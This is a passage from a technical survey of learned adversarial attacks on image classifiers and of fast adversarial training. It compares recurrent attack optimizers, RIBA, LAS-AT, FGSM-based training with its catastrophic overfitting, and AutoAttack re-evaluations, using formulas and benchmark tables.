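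How much computation MAMA saves depends on whether one counts backward passes as well as forward passes. A gradient attack needs a backward pass for nearly every forward pass, but AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which tries random changes and needs only forward passes. Suppose MAMA takes 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes, while AutoAttack takes 4,000 forward and 2,000 backward. MAMA then needs a quarter of the forward passes but a third of the computation, if both kinds of pass take equally long. AttackBench, the testing framework in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), gives every attack the same total number of forward and backward passes, which would be a better basis for comparing MAMA with AutoAttack.

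Neither count includes MAMA's training, which is much easier to justify if many people use the same trained optimizer on many defences than for a single test.

Yang and colleagues trained the optimizer on test images. This would invalidate most machine learning results, but it matters less here because an attacker in a robustness test may optimize directly on each test image, as PGD does. A small LSTM that applies the same rule to every pixel also cannot store thousands of separate perturbations. The overlap between training and test images still affects any claim about new images, because training may have fitted the optimizer's step lengths to this particular set.

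### Attacking without gradients

In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the classifier's output scores. Ruan and colleagues use two small LSTMs for such an attack, one to compute the updates and the other to determine where to query the classifier.

The attack lowers the function

f(x) = max( F_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of F_j(x), 0 ) + c · ‖x − x₀‖₁

where x₀ is the clean image and F gives the classifier's log probabilities. The first part measures the lead of the true class and becomes zero once the classifier is wrong. The second part charges for the total size of the perturbation, with c = 0.1 on MNIST and 0.25 on CIFAR-10. There is no fixed limit per pixel, so the results aren't comparable with those of PGD or MAMA.

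To estimate the gradient of f, the attack adds small random patterns uᵢ to the image and records how f changes:

ĝ = (1/μq) Σ [ f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x) ] uᵢ

Here μ is a small constant, and q is the number of random patterns, which is 20 on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. Each step also evaluates f(x), so a CIFAR-10 step requires 51 queries to the classifier.

These estimates are poor because the attack tests far fewer patterns than an image has pixels. For a loss that is nearly linear at this small scale, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly √(q / (q + d)), where q is the number of patterns and d is the number of pixel values. The cosine is about 0.16 on MNIST and 0.13 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1 for an estimate that points in exactly the right direction.

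Memory can improve on this. If the true gradient hardly changes over ten steps, averaging the ten estimates is as good as testing ten times as many patterns, and the cosine rises to 0.45 on MNIST and 0.37 on CIFAR-10 without more queries per step.

The LSTM seems to use its memory to smooth its updates. Ruan and colleagues tracked one pixel of an MNIST image during an attack and found that the estimated gradient fluctuated sharply, while the LSTM's updates changed much more smoothly. They compared the effect to that of Adam, a hand-designed optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients. The LSTM learned its smoothing from the training problems instead of following a formula.

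The other LSTM, called QueryRNN, uses the last gradient estimate and the last update at each pixel to predict how much the next random patterns should vary there. A larger variance makes the attack test that pixel more heavily. This helps when only some parts of the image matter, as with digits, where changes to an empty corner rarely affect the label.

But concentrating the search also biases it. If the patterns have variance v at a pixel, the estimated slope there is, on average, v times the true one, so it is too large where v is above 1 and almost zero where v is close to 0. Ruan and colleagues limited the bias by penalizing variances far from 1 during training. During the attack, they used the predicted variances at a random half of the steps and ordinary patterns at the others. Using the predictions more often made the attack converge faster but to a higher final loss.

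Training the optimizer by backpropagation requires the gradient of f. An attacker could train on a model whose gradients are available, then use the optimizer against other models. Without such a model, Ruan and colleagues propose estimating the gradient by slightly raising and lowering each pixel value in turn. This is accurate but takes two queries per pixel value, or 6,144 for one CIFAR-10 image. Repeating this at each of a run's 200 steps would take more than 1.2 million.

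The learned optimizer was trained on only 100 images from each dataset and tested on another 100, with ten attacks per image. It converged faster and reached a lower loss than zeroth-order versions of plain gradient descent, sign descent and Adam, all with tuned settings. The results are curves of the attack loss, so they don't give a success rate for a stated budget. Removing either LSTM made the attack slower or left it with a higher loss. QueryRNN helped less on a synthetic classification problem, perhaps because no part of that search space was reliably more important than the rest.

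Ruan and colleagues also varied the size of the MNIST perturbation from 49 to 784 values. Plain zeroth-order descent needed many more steps at the larger sizes. QueryRNN reduced the number of steps at every size, with the largest reduction at 784 values. It also brought the gradient estimates closer to the true gradient, which supports the explanation that it finds the important pixels.

The optimizer transferred well between tasks. After training on MNIST attacks and some fine-tuning, it did about as well on CIFAR-10 as one trained there from scratch. On the synthetic problem, the MNIST optimizer was almost identical to one trained for that purpose. For both transfers, Ruan and colleagues had to tune a new scale factor for the updates by hand on the new task. So the learned way of combining successive gradients carried over, but the step length remained specific to the task.

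### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a classifier on many images. Several early generators produced nearly universal patterns by accident. In *Learning to Generate Image Source-Agnostic Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), Zhao, Ram and colleagues trained a recurrent optimizer to find such patterns from very few images.

Each test problem provides four images, two from each of two classes. The optimizer uses these to construct a pattern, which the attacker then adds to four other images from the same classes. With so few images to work from, PGD overfits. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, its patterns fooled the classifier on all of the images used to make them but on less than 30% of the new ones.

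The remedy is a change to the optimizer's training objective. At each step, the optimizer receives the gradient from the seen images and updates the pattern. Training then measures the loss on the unseen images and adjusts the optimizer's weights φ to lower it:

min over φ of Σ wₖ · f(δₖ(φ); unseen images)

where δₖ is the pattern after k steps, f is the attack loss and wₖ is the weight on step k. The optimizer never gets a gradient from the unseen images while it builds the pattern, so it can lower this loss only by learning which kinds of updates carry over to other images. MAMA's split follows the same principle but holds out defences instead of images.

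Zhao and colleagues also derived an upper bound on how much this objective changes the training gradient compared with using the seen images throughout. The bound is proportional to √(1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the numbers of seen and unseen images, so it is ten times as large with four of each as with 400. This fits the intuition that the distinction matters when images are scarce, though an upper bound can't prove that the difference is large.

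The optimizer is another coordinate-wise LSTM with ten hidden units, and like that of Ruan and colleagues, it uses estimated gradients. Because the same small network runs on every pixel, it can construct a pattern of 784 values for MNIST or 3,072 for CIFAR-10 without any change. A competing method, MAML, learns a good starting pattern instead of an update rule, so what it learns for one image size doesn't fit another.

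All the learned methods in the results below were trained only on MNIST problems. The figures are success rates on unseen images after 200 steps, averaged over 100 test problems. S-UAP is a hand-designed method that derives its pattern from the classifier's internal features. The "standard" learned optimizer has the same design as the new one but trains on the loss on the images it is given.

| Method | MNIST, LeNet | CIFAR-10, LeNet | CIFAR-10, VGG-11 |
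|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| S-UAP | 63% | 42% | 38% |
| Learned starting pattern | 100% | – | – |
| Standard learned optimizer | 100% | 40% | 36% |
| Optimizer trained on unseen images | 100% | 50% | 48% |

The standard optimizer also trained on the additional images, but as part of the seen set, so its lower score on CIFAR-10 comes from how it used the images, not from having fewer of them. It was slightly worse than S-UAP in those two columns, so learning an update rule did not help there until the training objective changed.

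However, transfer was only partial. When the optimizer trained on problems from both datasets, its success on CIFAR-10 reached 100% within 100 steps, compared with 50% after 200 steps for the version trained only on MNIST. The version trained on both needed 55 steps on average to fool the classifier on every unseen CIFAR-10 image, while the standard optimizer needed 72 and the learned starting pattern 88. On MNIST, they needed 92, 125 and 137 steps, respectively. Its perturbations were also somewhat smaller than those of the other two learned methods, so the faster success didn't come from larger changes to the images.

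These problems are much easier than those in a usual robustness test. The classifiers had no defences, each problem involved only two classes, and large perturbations were penalized instead of being capped at a fixed size. So the experiment is better evidence about how to train an optimizer than about how dangerous universal perturbations are.

### Learned attacks since 2022

Most of the more recent learned attacks learn some part of the attack other than a recurrent update rule, often the starting point. *Boosting Black-Box Adversarial Attacks with Meta Learning* (2022) trains one shared perturbation on substitute models, without querying the target. The attacker then uses it to make a separate perturbation for each image. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026), a learned starting point raised a universal perturbation's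 success rate against GPT-4o on unseen images from 25.0% to 54.7% after 50 epochs of further optimization.

A generator can supply a different starting point for each image. *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (2023) combines such a generator with Square Attack and adapts the generator to a substitute model during the attack. Success improved further when the system first used the target's outputs to make the substitute more like the target. These updates address the problem of earlier generators becoming outdated.

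*DASH* (Nafi, 2026) learns how to combine several existing attacks. At each stage, the attacks generate adversarial examples, and the system blends these using learned weights and passes the result to the next stage. The goal is a perturbation that people are less likely to notice, which limiting how much each pixel can change doesn't guarantee.

*GENADA*, the generator for time series, comes closer to a learned optimizer when it runs repeatedly. At each of T steps, it takes the partly perturbed series as input and adds a change of at most ε/T. Unlike the recurrent optimizers, it has no hidden state. It also gets no gradient from the target, so an attack needs neither a backward pass nor access to the target's weights. The small steps limit its ability to correct mistakes. If the first three of six steps move a value in the wrong direction, the other three can at most return it to its original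 value.

Its training uses gradual unrolling. With six steps, backpropagation covers only the last two in the first epoch and one more in each later epoch, until it covers all six. This saves memory at first and lets the generator learn a short attack before a longer one. In another version, the generator learns to copy perturbations that a many-step version of FGSM has computed in advance. It can then train without gradients from the target. On three small datasets, the attacks were about as effective as the gradient-based ones and took less time to run, though the targets were fixed networks without defences.

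*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) presents RIBA, an attack that needs no training in advance. RIBA creates two small models for each image and discards them once the classifier misclassifies it.

One of these, the actor, consists of a mean and a spread for every pixel value, from which it draws perturbations at random. The other, the critic, is a network with six hidden units that predicts how well a perturbation will work. RIBA sends each perturbation to the target and scores it by

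r = max over k ≠ y of log C_k − log C_y

where C_k is the probability the target gives to class k. The score is positive if the attack succeeds. RIBA stores the perturbation with its score and then uses all stored pairs to improve both models. The critic learns to predict the scores, and the actor learns to produce perturbations with high predicted scores while keeping some randomness. After each query, RIBA updates the critic 40 times and the actor 120 times, none of which requires another query.

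The stored pairs are also a form of memory, but much more explicit than a hidden state. A recurrent optimizer compresses its history into a few numbers per pixel, using a rule learned on other images, whereas RIBA keeps every attempt on the current image and repeatedly learns from all of them. This would waste time in a white-box attack, where a new gradient is quick to compute, but it makes sense when the attacker pays for each query.

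Krone and colleagues tested RIBA on an undefended ResNet-18, using all 9,498 CIFAR-10 test images that the network classified correctly and a perturbation budget of 8/255. SimBA, like Square Attack, is a hand-written random search.

| Attack | Success | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 99.81% | 233 | 116 |
| Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |

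RIBA uses a median of 50 queries for a whole attack, about as many as the optimizer of Ruan and colleagues uses for a single step on CIFAR-10. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because Ruan and colleagues' optimizer also tries to make the perturbation small, but testing 50 random patterns for every gradient estimate clearly uses up a fixed query budget quickly.

Part of RIBA's lead may come from tuning. Krone and colleagues chose its settings on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the same kind of target as in this test, and ran the other attacks with the settings recommended for them. With mostly unchanged settings, RIBA's median query count was also 22.5% lower against a vision transformer on ImageNet, which suggests that tuning doesn't explain the whole lead.

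Reinforcement learning can also train an attacker in advance, as in the earlier systems RLAB and QTRL. Krone and colleagues consider this a different task, because black-box attacks usually have to treat each image independently and use few queries. Their objection also applies to the recurrent optimizers, since training one can use a great many queries.

Language models can also automate the design of attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether they can write code that breaks published defences for image classifiers. Such a model can change the loss, work around a step that blocks gradients or write a new attack, whereas MAMA's optimizer can change only the update rule inside an attack that people have designed. The comparison of CW with Xiong and Hsieh's optimizer showed that the loss sometimes matters more than the update rule.

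Research on the update rule itself has largely returned to hand-written designs. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) uses accumulated gradients to scale the update at each pixel, instead of moving every pixel by the same amount. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) shrinks the steps of sign-based attacks over time, and observes that recent, elaborate attacks on models that combine images and text still use PGD as their optimizer. A recurrent optimizer could learn per-pixel scaling and a schedule of step lengths, among other things, but both are possible without training a second network.

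## Rivals that keep the hand-written gradient step

Convolutional and recurrent attackers both replace PGD's update rule with a trained network, to strengthen the inner maximization or reduce its compute. Two other approaches have the same goals but keep the sign-gradient step. One trains a network to choose PGD's settings for each image. The other returns to a single FGSM step and fixes the failure that had made FGSM training unreliable.

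### LAS-AT: learning PGD's settings

PGD needs a budget, a step size and a number of steps, and researchers normally fix all three by hand for the whole of training. *LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a strategy network, a ResNet-18 that takes an image and outputs probabilities for budgets from 3/255 to 15/255, step sizes from 1/255 to 6/255, and 3 to 15 steps. If the budgets and step sizes go up in increments of 1/255, there are 1,014 possible combinations. The training program samples one combination from these probabilities, runs ordinary PGD with it, and trains the classifier on the resulting adversarial example.

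The strategy network learns from a score for each combination a that the program draws. With the weights that Jia and colleagues chose for the three terms, the score is

S = L(θ, xₐ, y) − 2 · L(θ′, x_b, y) − 4 · L(θ′, x, y)

Here xₐ is the image that PGD makes with combination a, and θ′ is the classifier's weights after one trial update on xₐ. The first term is the usual attack loss. The second tests robustness after the update by penalizing a high loss on x_b, the image that a standard ten-step PGD attack makes against the updated classifier. The third penalizes a high loss on the clean image after the same update. A good combination therefore has to produce images that both fool the classifier and are useful for training it.

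Backpropagation can't carry this score back to the strategy network, because a choice such as "seven steps" is discrete and has no derivative. Jia and colleagues used REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning, which needs only the derivative of the probability of the choice:

∇φ E[S] = E[ S · ∇φ log p(a | x; φ) ]

where φ stands for the strategy network's weights. A high score makes the chosen combination more likely relative to the others.

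Suppose the strategy network chooses only between five and ten steps, with equal probability, and the scores are 1.6 and 2.0. A single number s sets the probability of ten steps to 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Drawing ten steps gives a gradient of 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0 for s, and drawing five gives 1.6 × (−0.5) = −0.8. The average is 0.1, which correctly favours ten steps, but either draw alone is far from it. Even the average over 128 images would have a standard error of about 0.08. Subtracting the mean score of 1.8 first would give 0.1 for either draw. The update in the paper doesn't include this common correction, so the strategy network probably learns from a noisy signal.

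### Results and cost of LAS-AT

Jia and colleagues added the strategy network to three existing training methods: PGD with early stopping, TRADES, and AWP, which perturbs the classifier's weights as well as the images. The classifier was a WRN-34-10 for both CIFAR datasets and a PreActResNet-18 for Tiny ImageNet. Each cell gives the percent accuracy without the strategy network, then with it, at a test budget of 8/255.

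| Base method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Tiny ImageNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.17 / 86.23 | 51.69 / 53.58 | 27.86 / 29.03 | 13.78 / 16.74 |
| TRADES | 85.72 / 85.24 | 53.40 / 54.15 | 25.94 / 28.12 | 12.32 / 14.08 |
| AWP | 85.57 / 87.74 | 53.90 / 55.52 | 28.86 / 30.77 | 17.34 / 18.42 |

All nine AutoAttack scores improved, by 0.75 to 2.96 points, and clean accuracy usually rose too. With a larger classifier, WRN-70-16, the AWP version reached 57.61% on CIFAR-10, compared with 57.20% for what was then the best leaderboard entry without extra data.

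This is better evidence than exists for most learned attackers, but it isn't evidence of a stronger search. The strategy network can choose budgets of up to 15/255, almost twice the test budget, and late in training it mostly chose large ones. A larger budget raises the loss even if the search is no better. The gain may come from training some images on larger perturbations, from the gradual move towards harder examples, or from better step sizes. Fixing the budget at 8/255 and learning only the other two settings would help separate these explanations.

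The extra loss terms improved robustness modestly. With the attack loss alone, a ResNet-18 reached 49.06% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding the robustness term raised this to 49.34%, adding the clean term instead raised it to 49.20%, and using all three raised it to 49.89%. Jia and colleagues also prove that training converges, but the proof assumes that the objective is strongly concave in the strategy network's weights, which is unrealistic for a ResNet-18.

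Training took 365 minutes on a ResNet-18, 40% longer than the 261 minutes for PGD training. Scoring a combination requires a trial update and another ten-step attack, so updating the strategy network at every batch took 1,378 minutes. The recommended setting is k = 40. The paper describes k as the number of strategy updates per classifier update, but it must be the number of classifier updates per strategy update, because training gets faster as k grows. The result at k = 40 looks a little lucky, since accuracy under ten-step PGD was 54.29% there but between 53.53% and 53.89% at the other four values. PGD training reached 53.15%.

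### Catastrophic overfitting

LAS-AT makes adversarial training slower. FGSM was an obvious candidate for making it faster because it needs only one gradient, but classifiers trained with it often had no resistance to PGD. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that this failure could happen suddenly in the middle of training, and named it catastrophic overfitting.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) records one such collapse in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, FGSM had been almost as strong an attack as PGD, which never produced an average loss more than 5% higher.

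On the toy loss d − 3d², FGSM jumps to d = 0.3, past the maximum at d = 1/6. A classifier that trains only on FGSM's result can therefore lower the loss at 0.3 and leave the peak unchanged. *SORA* describes the same pattern in real networks. After a collapse, the classifier resists FGSM at some step sizes and fails at others, including smaller ones. Some of the adversarial examples used in training have a lower loss than the clean image, much like the examples behind label leaking.

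After this collapse, the gradients change direction sharply within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the cosine between the gradient at a clean image and the gradient at a random point in the box around it. This gradient alignment is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 in the collapse. A tiny network with one convolutional layer and four filters also collapsed, after one filter turned into an edge detector that amplifies fine noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

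Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, looked at the weights instead. Checkpoints every 25 batches showed that the collapse took about 75 batches. Pan then moved in a straight line from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Along the way, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, while the classifier lost 69% to 77% of its robustness under ten-step PGD. Training can't correct a change that barely affects its loss. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers another explanation, comparing the FGSM perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that a network learns to react to regardless of the rest of the image.

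### A random start

Wong and colleagues changed FGSM in two small ways. They started from a random point η in the box instead of the clean image, and made the step slightly larger than the budget:

δ = clip( η + 1.25ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)), −ε, ε )

At ε = 8/255, a pixel with a positive gradient reaches the upper edge if η is at least −2/255, which happens 62.5% of the time. Otherwise it stops between 2/255 and 8/255. The results below are for CIFAR-10 under a 50-step PGD attack with ten random restarts.

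| Training attack | Clean images | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues call their FGSM training method as effective as PGD training. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy was 4.6 points lower, but it took less than a fifth of the time. On MNIST, the gap was smaller, with 88.77% for FGSM and 89.90% for PGD at a budget of 0.3. The MNIST networks were small enough that they could also compute robust accuracy exactly at a budget of 0.1, without relying on an attack. It was 96.8% with FGSM training and 96.7% with PGD training.

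The paper reports training a classifier to 45% robust accuracy in six minutes, compared with about 83 hours for the original PGD code. Much of the speedup came from lower-precision arithmetic, a better learning rate schedule and a different network. With the same changes, PGD training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so the single step itself made training about 2.8 times faster.

Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by making the training examples more varied, which was also Jang and colleagues' reason for adding noise to L2LDA. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD perturbation to a corner of the box, as FGSM does. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so examples from the interior weren't necessary. They argue that the random start helps because it shortens the average perturbation to about the length of an FGSM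 step of 7/255. A linear estimate is more accurate over a shorter distance. With early stopping, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.35%, nearly the same as the 45.60% reached with the random start.

The random start also failed at larger perturbation budgets. Plain FGSM worked up to 6/255 and the random start up to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero again. At 16/255, even with early stopping, the random start reached 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD.

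### The gradient-alignment penalty

FGSM solves the inner maximization exactly if the gradient is the same everywhere in the box. So Andriushchenko and Flammarion left the attack alone and trained the classifier to keep its gradients aligned. Their method, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

Ω = E[ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

where η is a random point in the box. With two pixels and gradients of (1, 2) and (2, 1), the cosine is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.2. With (1, 2) and (2, −1), the penalty is 1. The length of the gradients doesn't matter, so the classifier can't reduce the penalty just by shrinking them.

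GradAlign prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 at every budget tested, up to 32/255, and in runs of up to 200 epochs. However, training took about three times as long as with FGSM, because the penalty contains gradients and lowering it requires differentiating through them.

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty methods trained with the same networks and schedule. On CIFAR-10, GradAlign took 5,612 seconds, about 20% less than the 7,027 seconds for PGD training with a running average of the classifier's weights. GradAlign reached 47.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, and PGD with averaging reached 50.49%. On Tiny ImageNet, GradAlign was both slower and less robust than PGD.

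### One-step training in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods come closer to PGD's results with less computation. FGSM-PGI starts each search from earlier perturbations instead of random noise. NuAT penalizes differences between the classifier's outputs for clean and perturbed images. LIET, published in 2025, removes label information during training, which addresses a problem similar to label leaking. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy from the benchmark, except for the last row.

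| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Minutes, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 117 |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 94 |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 49 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% | 44 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 43 |
| Pan, with resets | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% | 63 |

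The one-step methods used weight averaging, so the fair comparison is with PGD that also used it (first row). The best one-step methods match it on CIFAR-10 and slightly outperform it on the two harder datasets, in roughly half the time or less. Most one-step methods easily beat PGD without weight averaging, which reached only 44.33% on CIFAR-10.

The method in the last row penalizes the difference between clean and perturbed outputs in two ways. It also resets the weights to their running average if accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images drops by more than eight points. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this reset, and none collapsed with it. Four runs are too few to rule out an occasional failure, and the penalties needed different weights on each dataset. Resetting doesn't fix plain FGSM training, because the average drifts along with the weights. Pan also co-wrote the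 benchmark and LIET, so results from other groups would be useful.

Earlier repairs sometimes do worse in other groups' tests. *SORA* tested them on PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images, with one fixed configuration for each method. Two established methods, N-FGSM and AAER, had only 1.90% and 1.89% accuracy under AutoAttack, while SORA had 35.54%.

SORA adapts the step size to the curvature of the loss, which it estimates by comparing the gradients before and after a step. An optimizer with memory could use the same comparison to find the maximum of the toy loss. The comparison takes almost no extra computation in SORA, because ordinary training already computes both gradients. SORA then applies a running average of these estimates to the next batch.

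Removing SORA's adaptive step lowered accuracy on PathMNIST under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%. On CIFAR-10, however, SORA used the largest permitted step for almost all of training. The loss there was apparently linear enough that adapting the step size helped little, at least at 8/255.

The ranking of these methods also depends on the attack used to test them. In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) choose a perturbation budget for each image, as LAS-AT does, but they use a formula that gives larger budgets to images the classifier gets confidently right and smaller ones to the rest. Their one-step method, DDG, reached 59.33% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD, compared with 55.20% for LAS-AT combined with AWP. Under AutoAttack, LAS-AT scored higher, with 49.46% to DDG's 48.08%. By their estimate, DDG needed about a tenth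 of the computation.

FGSM can also be enough for fine-tuning a pretrained classifier. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compares it with seven-step PGD. At a budget of 4/255, the networks fine-tuned with FGSM had robust accuracy only 0.39 points lower on average.

### What is left for a learned attacker

Saving time is now a weak reason to train an attacker. LIET takes 37% as long as PGD in the benchmark, compared with 47% for Jiang and colleagues' Grad attacker, and LIET has no second network to design, train and keep stable. These percentages are only roughly comparable because the step counts and hardware differ, but a learned attacker would have to be much faster than the existing ones to be worth training for speed alone.

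FGSM-SDI trains a network to supply only the starting point of a single gradient step, but this hasn't solved the problem either. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, FGSM-SDI reached 46.31% accuracy under AutoAttack, while FGSM-PGI, which reuses old perturbations, reached 48.60%. FGSM-SDI had higher clean accuracy (83.55% versus 81.71%), so part of the difference may be the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

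PGD training with early stopping also weakens the remaining argument for a learned attacker, that it searches better and so produces a more robust classifier. Jia and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 this way and measured 55.08% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 54.32% for Jiang and colleagues' best attacker on the same architecture. Most of that attacker's apparent gain could therefore have come from the weak PGD baseline in Jiang and colleagues' comparison.

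A stronger search also seems to matter less in training than we would expect from the min-max formula. Wong and colleagues concluded that "defenders don't need strong adversaries during training", and the recent one-step results largely support this at 8/255. But if the training attack is too weak, the classifier can learn to evade it, and this risk grows with the budget. At 16/255, PGD leads the random start by eight points, so a better search has more room to help there than at 8/255. The main CIFAR-10 experiments with convolutional and recurrent attackers all used budgets of about 8/255.

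## Re-testing the trained classifiers with stronger attacks

Most of the robust accuracy figures for classifiers trained against learned attackers come from PGD and CW attacks run in the same paper that proposed the defence. These figures are upper bounds, because an attack can miss a harmful perturbation within the budget. This may happen because its steps are too long, its loss gives no usable gradient, or it stops too early.

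*RobustBench*, a public leaderboard and software library for robust classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes a small example with 50 CIFAR-10 images. A well-known robust network classifies 46 of them correctly. It still gets 29 right (58%) after an ordinary PGD attack and 27 (54%) after a version of PGD with automatic step sizes. A further attack with a different loss fools it on one more image, which lowers its measured robustness to 52%.

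### Four attacks with fixed settings

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, wanted a test that nobody has to tune. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with the same settings on every classifier:

- Auto-PGD (APGD) takes 100 steps to raise the cross-entropy loss.
- A second APGD uses a loss called DLR and aims at nine wrong classes in turn, with 100 steps for each. On CIFAR-10, that covers every wrong class.
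- FAB also aims at nine classes, but it looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack is a random search that uses only the classifier's output scores, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four.

APGD follows the sign of the gradient, as PGD does, and adds momentum: each update combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move. The step size η starts at 2ε, enough to cross a pixel's whole allowed range. In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks whether to halve η after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves η if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the highest loss hasn't improved since the last check and η wasn't halved then. After halving η, it restarts from the point with the highest loss so far.

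On the toy loss d − 3d², PGD with steps of 0.1 ended up alternating between 0.1 and 0.2, so only every second step raised the loss. Leaving momentum aside, APGD would therefore halve the step to 0.05 at the next review and restart from 0.2, the better of the two points. It would then alternate between 0.2 and 0.15, halve the step again and move from 0.15 to 0.175, where the loss is 0.0831, compared with a maximum of 0.0833.

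APGD is thus a hand-written optimizer that stores its last move, its best point and a count of successful steps, the kind of information a recurrent optimizer has to learn to keep. Its benefit is also similar in size to that of a recurrent optimizer. Across 43 classifiers, the best fixed-step version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with the cross-entropy loss, and APGD left 54.00%. Switching this PGD to the CW loss lowered the average to 50.42%, a much larger change, though several of these classifiers had severe gradient masking, which exaggerates the effect of the loss.

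### A loss that ignores scale

A classifier computes a raw score zᵢ, called a logit, for each class and converts the logits into probabilities pᵢ. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

−(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. If the classifier is almost certain of the true class y, every weight in this formula is close to zero. The computer may then round the whole gradient to exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. A classifier can get into this state merely by multiplying all its logits by a large constant, which changes none of its decisions.

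The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) avoids this by dividing one difference between logits by another:

DLR = −( z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Suppose there are three classes with logits 10, 8 and 5, and the first is correct. The loss is −2/5 = −0.4. Multiplying the logits by 100 leaves the loss at −0.4, while the true class's probability rises from 88% to a value that the computer rounds to 100%.

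The effect can be very large. One CIFAR-10 classifier in Croce and Hein's tests had 81.30% accuracy on clean images, 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy, and 41.16% under the targeted DLR attack.

### L2LDA under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 classifiers whose output involves no randomness. Robust accuracy was lower than in the original paper for all but one, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and by more than 30 for eight. The defences tested included adversarial interpolation training, which Jiang and colleagues had combined with their learned attacker, and L2LDA.

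| Classifier | Clean | Originally reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| L2LDA, CIFAR-10 | 78.91 | 37.40 | 37.76 | 34.96 | 35.50 | 44.33 | 34.95 |
| Interpolation, CIFAR-10 | 90.25 | 68.7 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
| PGD-trained, MNIST | 98.53 | 89.62 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |
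| L2LDA, MNIST | 98.47 | 94.61 | 94.05 | 93.56 | 94.74 | 88.00 | 87.99 |

On CIFAR-10, L2LDA lost 2.45 points, compared with 3.00 for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues and 3.35 for TRADES. Square Attack was much weaker than the attacks that use gradients, as expected when the gradients are informative. So the robustness that Jang and colleagues reported was mostly real, though it was low and they had used a very small network.

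On MNIST, L2LDA's classifier had appeared five points more robust than the PGD-trained one, but under AutoAttack it was half a point less robust. Almost all of its 6.62-point drop came from Square Attack, the only one of AutoAttack's four attacks that doesn't use gradients.

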